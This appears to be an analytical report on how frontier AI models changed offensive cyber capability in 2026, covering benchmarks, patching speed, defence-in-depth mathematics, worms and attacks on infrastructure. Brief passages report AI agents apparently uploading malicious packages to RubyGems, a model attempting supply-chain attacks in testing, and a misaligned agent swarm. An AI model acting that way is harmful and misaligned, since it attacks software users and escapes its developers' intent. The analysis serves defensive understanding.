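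Finer-grained tests show a large but less dramatic difference between those two models. The security firm Irregular gave them tasks on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. On Irregular's tests of complete attacks, Mythos Preview had scored 29% and its successor Mythos 5 had scored 37%, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%.

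The models have also reached the maximum score on some of the tests. In June, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, among the benchmarks on which models could still improve. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on it. So the faster pace continued after Mythos, and AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts during the year.

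### Could older and smaller models do the same?

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could more searching. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use to companies that searched their own software, and a firm that searches much more code will find more flaws even with last year's model.

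Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Researchers had examined curl's code heavily for years, and several AI tools had already scanned it. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems to any "more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. That suggests older models could find most of what Mythos could, but one very clean program is weak evidence about the millions of neglected ones.

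According to Epoch AI, the security start-up Aisle said that even some small open models, which anyone can download and run, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. If so, restricting Mythos would provide very little protection.

The problem with this comparison is that recognising a flaw somebody has already found is easier than finding it. A program can show every piece of code to a cheap model in turn, but the main obstacle is false alarms. Suppose a large product has 100,000 pieces of code and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that recognises 90% of the flaws but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound code will report nine real flaws and about 5,000 false ones. An expert who spent an hour on each report would need more than two years of full-time work to check them all. If the model were tested only on the flawed pieces, it would score 90%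 and the test would not reveal the false alarms.

A model that can build exploits can do much of this checking itself, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Four of the five reports in the curl result were false alarms, which doesn't fit this view well, but the other users Epoch AI cites broadly agree with it. Aisle's finding doesn't cover building an exploit or moving through a network. In Anthropic's own tests, earlier models could rarely build an exploit that let an attacker run any program they chose, whereas Mythos often could.

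The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI data in which open models trailed the best closed models by about four months on single tasks and about seven months on The Last Ones, a cyber range. The gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the range as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, while Mythos 5 nearly completed it.

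If open models stayed seven months behind, they would match the first Mythos around the end of 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of 2027. AISI warns against this sort of projection, because its measurements don't show whether open models can copy the most recent jumps.

### Ability without skill

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thinks the important change is in who can attack. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he argues that for most of history people could do only what they had learned to do. Computers let people do things they had no skill in, because they could run a program without understanding it. He argues that AI is now widening this gap between skill and ability, because a model needs only a rough instruction to do work that once took years of training.

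Long before AI, people who knew little about hacking could attack computers with tools that others had written. Experienced hackers in the 1990s called them "script kiddies." There were many of them, and teenagers like "mafiaboy" caused some of the largest outages of their time.

Schneier also thinks long training makes people less likely to misuse dangerous skills, because it teaches professional ethics. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, yet murderous doctors are rare. People who gain such abilities without the training are outside the profession and don't follow its rules.

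This claim fits medicine better than hacking. Many skilled hackers taught themselves, and the people who built Emotet and ran ransomware gangs were highly skilled but had few scruples. A long apprenticeship may still screen out people who are impulsive or easily bored, but that is a weaker claim than Schneier's. His overall argument doesn't depend on that claim, though, since a larger pool of attackers would include more people with unusual motives.

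One reader of Schneier's blog objected that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, because defences that stop one of them will stop all of them. This was largely true of the old tools, because an attack program would fail against a patched server no matter how many people ran it.

AI agents don't behave like this, because they make different choices on each attempt. The first version of Mythos failed to finish The Last Ones seven times out of ten with the same goal and the same network. If an attacker ran it ten times, with a 30% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one run succeeded would be:

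1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

In a real network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders, which is another reason the absence of defenders from the tests matters. But the example shows how an agent differs from a script. When a tool failed, a script kiddie had to wait for an expert to write a new one. An AI agent can look for another route, so each attack no longer depends on an expert having prepared for that particular target.

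Schneier goes too far when he says that small open models, especially in groups, are "just as good as the frontier models". AISI's results show a gap of months, which is short enough to affect his timing more than his conclusion. He was more cautious in April, when he and Barath Raghavan called Mythos "a real but incremental step" in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*. They added that a series of small steps can hide a large change, since people compare each model with the one before. Models from a year earlier might have found the same flaws as Mythos, but models from five years earlier could not have.

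### Which limit has moved

Two NCSC statements from late 2026 differ on what AI adds to attacks because they describe different systems. On 24 November the NCSC said that the AI tools it was seeing in attacks exploited no new weaknesses and "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Those attackers were mostly combining existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about the strongest models available, which AISI had tested with their safeguards off. Even those models often need only simple methods. When AI agents reached real systems outside their test environments in the summer, most got in by basic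 means such as reusing exposed passwords.

On capability alone, there is decent but limited evidence of a jump above the trend. Mythos was ahead of the trend at building exploits, probably by several months, and GPT-6 Astra was another large advance. But the trends are based on little more than a year of data, and the estimates of how far the models exceeded them have wide ranges.

The case that AI has crossed a threshold is stronger. Until April 2026, no publicly known model could take over even AISI's small, undefended network from start to finish. By November, two models could take over a hardened network every time, inventing parts of the method as they went, for the price of a few hours of skilled labour or less. In the spring, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that he thought Mythos had crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became frightening, though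 he did not consider it a break in the trend after allowing for its greater size and the time that had passed.

AI systems can now supply the expertise needed to build exploits and find a way through an unfamiliar network that nobody is monitoring. No published test shows that they can do the same while a competent security team is trying to stop them, and AISI's only test range with industrial equipment was undefended. A shortage of skilled people no longer protects a poorly monitored organisation from an attacker who can get a strong model without safeguards. Few attackers could legally or easily get such a model at the end of 2026, but that protection will be short-lived if open models stay only several months behind the strongest models.

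## Do attackers gain more from AI than defenders?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and some have already gained a lot from them. The makers of widely used software can search their own code before criminals do and permanently remove the flaws they find. Organisations that install fixes slowly or have nobody watching their networks get much less help from AI, and for now attackers probably gain more than they do.

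### From a discovery to an installed fix

When a model finds a flaw, the discovery is at first equally useful to attackers and defenders, because an attacker can use it to write an exploit and the program's maker can use it to write a patch. According to *A Mythos moment?*, models suit both jobs because each step of an attack produces an error message, a log or a piece of code that shows whether it worked. A defender's model can follow the same steps to find the weakness first.

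After that, the defender still has to check the flaw, decide how urgent it is, write a fix and distribute it, according to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Customers then have to install the fix. If 5,000 clinics use a program, all 5,000 have to install the same patch, while an attacker can use one exploit on any clinic that hasn't installed it.

The patch also helps the attacker, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. AI speeds this up. Healey cites a test by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview started from known flaws and built eight different working exploits within hours, for well under $20,000.

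Attackers can also check an AI's work more easily than defenders can, because they only need to see whether an exploit works. Defenders have to make sure a patch stops the attack without breaking anything else, and a hasty patch can itself cause an outage.

A project by researchers Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft shows how much faster flaws can be found than fixed. They used AI agents to search Windows drivers, the programs that connect hardware to the operating system. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, reports that they found more than 100 exploitable flaws in 30 days, at about $4 per flaw, in products from companies such as Intel, Nvidia and Dell. In Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, the researchers say they reported 15 critical flaws to eight companies and only one flaw was patched.

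### Three hours and 243 days

Healey's figures of 3 hours to exploit a flaw and 243 days to patch one describe different groups of flaws, so the difference between them is weak evidence that defenders can't keep up.

The 3-hour figure probably comes from Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers use new flaws. The site counts from the day a US government database publishes a flaw to the first confirmed attack, so a negative number means that the attack came first. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives an average of 304 days for flaws from 2021, which matches the "10 months" that Healey gives for five years ago. The average for 2026 stood at 2.4 days in May and minus 23 hours in August, according to Gerlach, so 3 hours in July would fit.

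The average includes only flaws that attackers are known to have used, about 3,500 (1.5%) of the 235,000 published since 2018. As far as anyone knows, most flaws are never attacked, so the typical new flaw is not under attack within three hours. The May average for 2026 was based on only 44 flaws.

Recent averages are also too low, because slow attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers use five of this spring's flaws at these times: 5 days before publication, 3 days before, on the day itself, 1 day after and 400 days after. The true average is about 79 days after publication, but until the last attack happens, it appears to be 1.75 days before publication. This bias can therefore make an average negative, which Gerlach says is impossible, but only if some of the attacks really came before publication.

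The early averages may be too high. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) points out that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018, so researchers had to match old attacks to flaws years later. The government database also often publishes a flaw after it is public elsewhere. If a researcher describes a flaw on Monday, criminals use it on Wednesday and the database lists it on Friday, the Zero Day Clock site counts it as a zero-day. The blogger's own database, VulnDB, recorded 89 zero-days in 2024, while the site had 320. VulnDB is a commercial product, so its staff have a reason to criticise free data, but the objection about dates is sound.

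Attackers have probably become faster, though by less than the site's chart suggests. Google's figures, which Gerlach quotes, are more useful for deciding how quickly to patch. Of the flaws that attackers first used after disclosure, they used 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month.

The 243 days matches a figure in Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026). Veracode sells tools that scan applications for flaws, many of them in code that customers wrote themselves. Half of the flaws were still open after 243 days. This is weak evidence of how long a hospital takes to install an update from Microsoft. About 80% of the flaws were of low or medium severity, which a sensible team may leave for later.

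The 243-day figure is a half-life, meaning that half of the flaws were still open after 243 days. Healey calls it an average, but about 28% of flaws were still open after two years and 10% after five, which implies an average of more than a year. For flaws in code from outside suppliers, the half-life was 358 days.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches is a better match for Google's figures. Its figures on fixing flaws cover those on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, organisations took 43 days to fix these flaws fully, up from 32 the year before, while the number of critical flaws facing a typical organisation rose by about half. The Center calls the 43 days a mean, but Tenable, which supplied some of the data, calls it a median in *Vulnerability Watch*. Of the breaches in Verizon's report,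 31% began with an exploited flaw, more than with any other method.

Other measures differ on whether flaws are being fixed faster or slower. Edgescan's *What the 2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report tells us* gives an average of 55 days to fix serious flaws in applications in 2025. SecurityBrief's *Synack report says vulnerability testing gap widens* (2026) says customers of Synack, a testing firm, cut their average time by 47% that year. People who pay for such testing probably care more about security than most.

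The realistic gap is therefore weeks long. Attackers who exploit a flaw that has a patch usually start within a month, and a typical organisation takes about six weeks to fix it. Patching speed makes no difference for zero-days until a patch exists.

### What defenders have gained so far

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. The best-known result came from Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*. The number of security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold in a month after the announcement, as *A Mythos moment?* shows. That count covers fixes from every source, but Mythos probably accounts for much of the jump.

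Attackers can no longer use those 271 flaws against an updated copy of Firefox. Browsers usually update themselves, so the fixes reach most users quickly. Schneier expects AI to search all new software for flaws before release, and thinks this will eventually give defenders the advantage.

Schneier suspects that Anthropic restricted Mythos because it lacked the computing power for a general release, making "a virtue out of necessity". OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as capable, became publicly available within weeks. Project Glasswing therefore gave its members only a short lead, although free use of the model helped them search more code than they might have paid to search.

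Permanently fixing a flaw helps defenders most if the number of flaws is limited. Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox don't show whether it is. If Firefox had 300 flaws that a model could find, Mozilla has removed about 90% of them. If it had 10,000, Mozilla has removed less than 3%, and attackers have almost as many left to find as before.

Programmers also keep adding new flaws while old ones go unfixed. Veracode found that the share of organisations with flaws more than a year old rose from 74% to 82% in a year. It also reported in 2025 that AI-written code failed 86% of tests for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a website visitor's browser. Newer models write better code, so that figure may now be too high. But they also help people write far more code, so the total number of flaws can still rise even if the rate falls.

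By the bulletin's count, about 7 critical flaws were published each day from 2018 to 2021, 10 from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 after 1 April 2026. The rise could mean that defenders are using up the supply of undiscovered flaws faster, or that the supply is larger than people thought. The software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown. A fall in the rate over the next year or two, while models keep improving, would be good evidence that the supply is running out.

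Some flaws will remain even after AI models find them. Schneier notes that many systems can't be patched and that the owners of many others never patch them. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital scanner whose maker has stopped issuing updates, the hospital will have no patch to install, but an attacker might be able to use the flaw.

### How many flaws must defenders fix?

A small model shows why fixing most flaws may not be enough. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws in a product, and an attacker independently finds ten of the original flaws. The chance that at least one of the ten is still open is:

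1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If defenders have fixed 99% of flaws, the chance falls to about 10%. But if AI lets the attacker find a hundred flaws instead of ten, the chance goes back up to 63%. In this model, a tenfold increase in the number of flaws the attacker finds cancels a tenfold reduction in the share left open.

A flaw counts as fixed only when the patch is installed on the victim's own computers. Even if a software maker has written patches for 99% of the flaws in its products, a customer who has installed only half of those patches has little protection.

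The model assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, but they often don't. If both run the same AI model on the same code, they will find many of the same flaws, and defenders may have already fixed all ten that the attacker finds. The more the searches overlap, the more each fix takes away from attackers. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied this kind of overlap using a rare collection of zero-days, because a government that keeps a flaw secret needs to know how likely others are to find it.

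The assumption can also be wrong in ways that favour the attacker. An attacker who searches an old, neglected program that no defender has checked has a much better chance than 65%. So does an attacker with a newer model than the defenders used, because it can find flaws the older one missed. Defenders therefore have to repeat the search whenever a much stronger model appears.

### Does defence in depth still work?

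An open flaw gets an attacker past only one layer of protection. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists among attackers' advantages that they need to succeed only once, and among defenders' advantages that attackers must get through every defence. Both are true, because an attacker can fail many times, but the attempt that succeeds has to get past every layer in its way.

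A second illustrative model combines the two. Suppose a network has three independent layers, and each stops 90% of attempts. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

AI agents could weaken defence in depth even if they are no better at breaking any single layer, because they vary their approach. A thousand copies of an old worm would have amounted to roughly one attempt, since they all did the same thing. Lohn made this argument in an article for *The National Interest*, which CSET summarises as a warning that core defences are breaking down against attackers who adapt and operate at scale.

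Lohn's own mathematics is more reassuring. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses the same model in a general form. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, and attackers make *N* attempts, the chance of at least one break-in is:

1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ

Adding a few layers has a large effect because the chance that an attempt succeeds falls exponentially with the number of layers. In the example above, where each new layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, a fourth layer cuts the chance of a break-in from 63% to about 10%, and a fifth cuts it to 1%.

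Many weak layers of defence can also work. In one of Lohn's examples, an attacker who makes five attempts against ten layers that each fail 43% of the time has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. By the same formula, about 25 such layers would keep the chance that low against a million attempts. Lohn considers such increases small compared with the growth in attacks. But 15 more layers would be a lot for a company, and Lohn concedes that extra defences can slow computers, annoy staff and cost money.

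The layers would also have to be independent. Suppose that in one organisation in a hundred, attackers can easily get a single administrator's password that opens all three layers. The average chance that one attempt succeeds then rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Adding a fourth layer that the same password opens would only reduce it to 1.01%. When layers share a weakness, adding more does little, so fixing the password should come first.

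Attempts may also be less independent than they look. A thousand runs of one AI model share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so they might amount to only fifty independent attempts. The chance of breaking through three independent layers would then be about 5%, not 63%.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once they get past a layer, they can do so every time afterwards. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts, such an attacker fails 27 times on average before getting through all three. An attacker who starts afresh each time would need about a thousand attempts.

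An attacker who learns from each attempt always gets in eventually unless someone notices. If defenders have a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, about a quarter of attackers would get through 27 attempts unseen. More layers of defense help here too, because they force the attacker to make more attempts. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the same 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that even one of a hundred thousand attackers gets in would be less than 5%. Doubling the number of layers or the detection rate would reduce that chance to about one in a hundred million.

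That result assumes that defenders who catch an intruder find and repair every layer the intruder broke. A large bank might manage this, but a small water utility with nobody checking alerts has a detection rate close to zero, and in this model no number of layers would stop a patient attacker there.

Speed matters mainly when only one side gains it. Lohn models layers of defense that only delay an intruder until defenders can respond. If both sides become twice as fast, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, though attackers have time for more attacks. If defenders would detect an intruder once per layer on average, the intruder would get through five layers unnoticed 0.7% of the time. That would rise to 8% if only the intruder became twice as fast.

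Hutchins argues in MalwareTech that defenders should not rely on acting faster than intruders. The average criminal moves from the first computer to another in 29 minutes, so an organisation that needs 30 minutes to shut an intruder out is too slow, even if an AI system spots the break-in instantly. The fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's records took 27 seconds. Organisations are often slow to respond because several departments may have to agree before anyone disconnects a machine.

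The controls Hutchins recommends work however fast the attacker moves. Intruders often take passwords, or scrambled versions that work just as well, from a computer's memory. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps them in a separate area that the intruder can't reach. Another Windows feature gives every computer a different administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't unlock the other computers. Hutchins also recommends dividing the network into separate segments. Security software can also automatically disconnect any computer where someone tries to steal passwords, because employees almost never do this by accident.

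In the second model, these measures bring the success rate of a given method close to zero, so a thousand attempts by that method are no better than one. The argument is weaker because an AI agent can look for another method. The strongest models did so in every completed run on AISI's hardened network, which had automatic protection but no defenders. Hutchins would not be surprised that it fell, because he considers a security team the necessary last line of defence. His advice is sound, but the test suggests that ordinary controls need people or automatic responses behind them.

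Hutchins also argued in September that AI attacks cost too much. He estimated that each successful takeover of AISI's easier network with Mythos had cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. That objection is now out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on a harder network was $168.

### Who pays?

*A Mythos moment?*, which presents its authors' views and not those of the Bank for International Settlements, describes an imbalance in which a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. A tool that makes it easier to find that way in can therefore favour attackers even if both sides adopt it equally fast.

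The bulletin estimates that a complete attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, roughly 20% of that with a rival such as GPT-5.5, and $50 to $100 with a budget model such as DeepSeek. These are prices per attempt, and weaker models fail more often. If a $75 attempt works one time in a hundred, each success costs $7,500, which is no cheaper than a Mythos attack that always works. Attackers would also risk detection during the 99 failed attempts.

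Defenders also have to run AI models, and *Tipping the Scales* lists the growing cost of running the best ones among the reasons AI might favour attackers. That cost is hardest on what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software and have too few security staff. AI may one day help a rich company prove that its code is free of certain flaws, but these organisations are still trying to carry out basic security measures.

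Software makers have a cost advantage that the comparison with a single attacker leaves out. Mozilla can search Firefox once and protect all its users, while rival criminal gangs may each have to pay for their own search. But a firm that pays to find a flaw in shared software receives only part of the benefit, because the discovery also protects its competitors. It may therefore spend less on searching than would be best for everyone. The bulletin calls for governments and industry to coordinate searches and share the results.

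### The umbrella and the window

Large technology companies could do much of this work for smaller customers. Healey calls this an "AI-cyberdefense umbrella", under which AI companies and big platforms would find flaws, apply fixes and watch for intruders. A clinic with one technician could then have some of the protection a bank has.

Healey thinks the umbrella may eventually succeed, but only under several conditions. People have to act on what the models find, which organisations have often failed to do. Governments also have to let the services run. The US government briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, and a similar shutdown would be a serious problem for a hospital that depended on such models for protection. Countries without large AI companies would have to trust American or Chinese ones to defend their power and water systems, if they could afford the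 services.

Healey expects even a successful umbrella to miss much of the equipment that already falls outside normal defences, such as industrial controllers and home routers. The umbrella would also create new shared points of failure.

On 27 August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and dozens of others said in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Some of the signatories sell those defences, but the argument that time is limited doesn't depend on their word.

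Defenders' head start will shrink as open-weight models spread, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. AISI measured these models as about seven months behind the best closed ones at taking over a network. If that gap lasts, defenders have about seven months after each new closed model appears to fix the vulnerabilities it finds before attackers can freely use a similar model. They have less time if criminals steal access to the closed model or get round its safeguards.

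Whether seven months is enough depends on how fast an organisation fixes flaws. An organisation with Veracode's half-life of 243 days would fix about 45% of its flaws in that time. One that fixed half of its remaining flaws every 43 days, using Verizon's figure as a median, would fix about 97%. In the first model above, an attacker who found ten flaws would be almost certain to find at least one still open at the slower organisation, but would have only about a 26% chance at the faster one. The last few flaws usually take longest to fix, so 97% is optimistic. Even so, a seven-month lead greatly helps an organisation that installs fixes within weeks, but does very little for one that takes most of a year.

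## What would it take to turn AI attacks into a large-scale outage?

An attacker who finds an unfixed flaw can break into an organisation, but most break-ins cause no outage. To cause a large one, an attacker has to reach many systems or one shared point of failure, disable what they reach, and keep it down for longer than a quick repair takes. The attacker also has to want an outage, or at least not mind causing one.

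Most attacks lack at least one of these. In 2020 Russian spies hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The spies could have caused widespread disruption, but they wanted to read documents and stay unnoticed, so nothing stopped working.

### Worms and botnets

SQL Slammer shows how far a simple worm could get without AI. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. The whole worm fitted into a single short message, so an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies.

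A standard equation describes this kind of spread:

dI/dt = K·I·(1 − I/N)

Here *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* is the total number the worm can infect, and *K* is the number of others that each infected machine infects per second at the start. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. As the worm spreads, this share shrinks and more of the worm's attempts land on machines it has already infected.

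Early on, the bracket is close to 1, so infections double every 0.69/*K* seconds. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, so *K* was about 0.08 and each infected machine found a new victim roughly every 12 seconds. With *N* at 75,000 and one machine infected at the start, the equation implies that half of the victims were infected after 2 minutes 18 seconds and 90% after 2 minutes 45 seconds.

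The real Slammer worm followed the curve closely at first, then fell behind it because its own traffic clogged the network. It reached its full rate of more than 55 million attempts a second after about three minutes, but took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of its victims. The congestion stopped most of Bank of America's cash machines from working and forced an emergency call centre near Seattle to go back to paper.

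No human team can respond in three minutes, so making a worm faster would gain an attacker almost nothing. Slammer tried addresses at random from about 4.3 billion, so *K* equals each machine's attempts per second times *N*, divided by 4.3 billion. The table uses this relation, which ignores congestion, to compare a faster worm with one that can infect more machines.

| Version of the worm | Time to infect half | Machines infected in the end |
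| --- | --- | --- |
| Slammer as measured | 138 seconds | 75,000 |
| Twice as many attempts per second | 69 seconds | 75,000 |
| Twice as many vulnerable machines | 73 seconds | 150,000 |
| Ten times as many vulnerable machines | 17 seconds | 750,000 |

AI would therefore matter mainly by raising *N*. Slammer exploited a single flaw, which Microsoft had patched six months earlier. A worm with exploits for several zero-days could infect machines of different makes, including fully updated ones, and might get through some of the routers and firewalls that ended the first worm era.

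AI could also help a worm keep spreading after defenders respond. Network operators contained Slammer within hours by blocking the one type of message it used, and the worm could not change. An attacker with an AI agent might have a new version ready the same day.

A worm that used a model to work out how to break into each network would spread much more slowly than one that used only ordinary code. Suppose each captured network led to one more every 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on AISI's hardened network. Reaching 75,000 networks would then take more than ten days, giving defenders considerable time to respond, and would cost about $12.6 million at $168 each. An attacker would probably do better to use AI to prepare the exploits and ordinary code to spread the worm.

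Researchers have started to build worms with AI. According to the notes to a 2026 GRC security podcast, the first AI-enabled internet worm has been created. The WeChat worm that the firm Calif built with AI help had a very large *N*, since WeChat has more than a billion accounts. But all of those accounts depend on one company, which could block the worm's messages centrally, whereas nobody could do that for the whole internet in 2003.

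The Mirai botnet of 2016 is further evidence that reach matters more than speed. It hijacked home cameras, video recorders and routers, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese news article, Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and peaked above 600,000 that November. Slammer had infected about as many in ten minutes as Mirai did on its first day, but Mirai ended up about eight times larger.

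In October 2016, someone used devices infected with Mirai malware to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Users in the United States and Europe couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix and many other sites for much of the day, although the sites' own servers were working. The attacker had apparently meant to hit Sony's PlayStation gaming network. The young men who wrote Mirai had wanted to knock rival Minecraft servers offline.

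Botnets have since grown without bringing the internet down. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets that had infected a total of more than 3 million devices, five times Mirai's peak. 凤凰网 reports that their operators had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks and rented the devices to other criminals. The companies that carry and protect internet traffic have also added a lot of capacity since 2016, so a flood like the one that overwhelmed Dyn that year might now have little effect. A botnet's size is therefore little help in predicting the outage it could cause unless one also knows its target.

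### Shared suppliers

The attack on Dyn caused a large outage because so many websites depended on one supplier. Cloud companies are more obvious targets, but they divide their computers into regions so that a fault in one should not spread to the rest. Those regions still share some services. The Amazon outage of October 2025 began when an automatic system deleted the address record of a database service in one region, and services that relied on the database then failed.

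Dyn ran part of the domain name system, which turns a name such as a bank's web address into a computer's numeric address. The top level of this system is hard to stop because twelve organisations run well over a thousand machines in many countries behind its 13 main addresses. An attack on all 13 in October 2002 hardly affected ordinary users. Individual companies often have much less redundancy and may use only one supplier for their own names.

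A routing failure can cut off a whole company. L0pht said in 1998 that it could disrupt internet routing. In October 2021 a maintenance mistake disconnected Facebook's data centres, and its systems then withdrew the routes that other networks used to reach them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. The engineers' tools ran on the same network, so staff had to go to the data centres in person and had trouble getting in. If an attacker caused the same failure, the same problems would slow the repair.

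Software updates give an attacker the widest reach, since customers have already agreed to install whatever the supplier sends. The spies who breached SolarWinds used this route, and so did NotPetya, which destroyed data instead of copying it. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that researchers concluded OpenAI's agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages in May 2026 to RubyGems, a public library of components for Ruby programs. RubyGems had not confirmed that the agents were responsible when 凤凰网 reported the finding in September. The case shows only an attempt to use this route, because programmers would still have had to choose those packages.

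A careful supplier sends an update to a few customers first, so if it breaks the computers of the first 1%, the other 99% are safe. But this only catches problems that appear immediately. It could miss something like the SolarWinds back door, which stayed idle for up to two weeks.

Withdrawing a bad update may not end the outage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. An attacker who wanted a long outage would try to cause that kind of damage. A company with tested backups and enough technicians would recover much sooner than one without them.

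Encryption is another shared point of failure, although no single company runs it. Banks, phones and software makers all use the same few mathematical methods to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Someone who broke one of those methods might be able to forge a supplier's signature on an update, so that computers accepted a malicious program as genuine. The usual remedy, a patch, would also be in doubt because customers could not tell whether it really came from its maker. Replacing the method would mean changing equipment and software in almost every organisation.

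### Power and water

Hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine at least twice, and investigators attribute both attacks to Russia. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and switched off about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to the US Department of Homeland Security. The intruders also wiped computers, disabled equipment that the control rooms used to operate the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout.

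Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took up to six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for months. The attackers had been preparing inside the office networks since the spring.

The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit one large substation north of Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity use at that hour. This time a program sent the switching commands itself. Staff again restored power by hand, in a little over an hour. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that switching the power back on might damage the substation. That attempt failed, but if it had worked, the outage might have lasted weeks, because large electrical equipment takes a long time to replace.

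These attacks show that hackers can black out part of a country, and that trained staff can limit the outage to a few hours. A grid with more automation and fewer field engineers might take longer to recover. Accidents can cause much larger blackouts. In April 2025, a failure with no known attacker cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and operators needed about 16 hours to restore it fully.

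AI could shorten the months of preparation by reading manuals and mapping unfamiliar control systems. A model has completed AISI's simulated industrial attack, but the simulation had no defenders. Nobody has published a test in which a model causes lasting damage to real equipment. An attacker would also need to know how the rest of the grid would react.

Water is harder to stop across a whole country, because most towns have their own system. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and breaking into one does not give access to the next. But utilities buy the same equipment. In late 2023, a group linked to Iran got into controllers from one Israeli manufacturer at several American utilities, some of which had kept the factory password. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the staff switched to manual operation and the water kept running. Cheap AI agents could repeat such break-ins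 at hundreds of small utilities, which would have been tedious for human hackers. Each utility could still respond as Aliquippa did if it had someone who knew how to run the pumps by hand.

### Amodei's warning

Amodei describes something much larger than any of these events. He writes of a "worry" that in 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and he puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Some press accounts changed his claim. Franzen, for example, gave the period as "within half a year", which is only the near end of Amodei's range.

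Amodei's claim is about what a swarm of AI agents might be able to do between March and September 2027 if it were as misaligned as the one in a recent incident but more capable. By "misaligned" he means that the agents pursue aims their developers did not intend. He does not explain how such a swarm would take over the internet or how he arrived at the damage figure. One event of that size would rival the roughly $350 billion that Johansmeyer counts for all major cyber events since 1998.

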